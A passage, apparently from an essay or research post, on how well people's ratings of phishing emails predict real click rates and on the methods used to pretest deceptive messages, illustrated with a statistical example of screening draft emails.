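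Rating studies can also collect people's reasons for their judgments, such as the complaints about wrong details and unexpected channels in the same survey. The Braunschweig trial measured real behaviour in thousands of people, but its 19 survey responses give almost no information about why people clicked.

It may also be better to ask people what they would do with an email than how convincing it is. *Persuasive Message Pretesting Using Non-Behavioral Outcomes* reviewed 317 studies and found that messages' relative effects on attitudes and intentions closely matched their relative effects on behaviour. Those studies measured what people thought or intended after seeing a message, not their opinion of the message. A phishing study could do the same by hiding one test email among ordinary mail in a mock inbox and comparing what different groups say they would do with it. The review's finding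 doesn't conflict with the hospital study by Jalali and colleagues, which tested whether intentions predict which people click, rather than which emails get clicks. But nobody seems to have checked whether the method works when the message depends on deception.

Ratings can plausibly screen out very weak emails, since raters and real targets agreed about old scam emails, but they work less well among more similar emails. Suppose a security team has 20 drafts and discards the half that a panel finds most suspicious. If ratings and true click rates have a correlation of about 0.3 in strength, the corrected estimate for the Arizona students, the remaining drafts will be somewhat more effective on average. But the team would still discard the most effective draft about one time in four, compared with one time in two if it discarded half at random.
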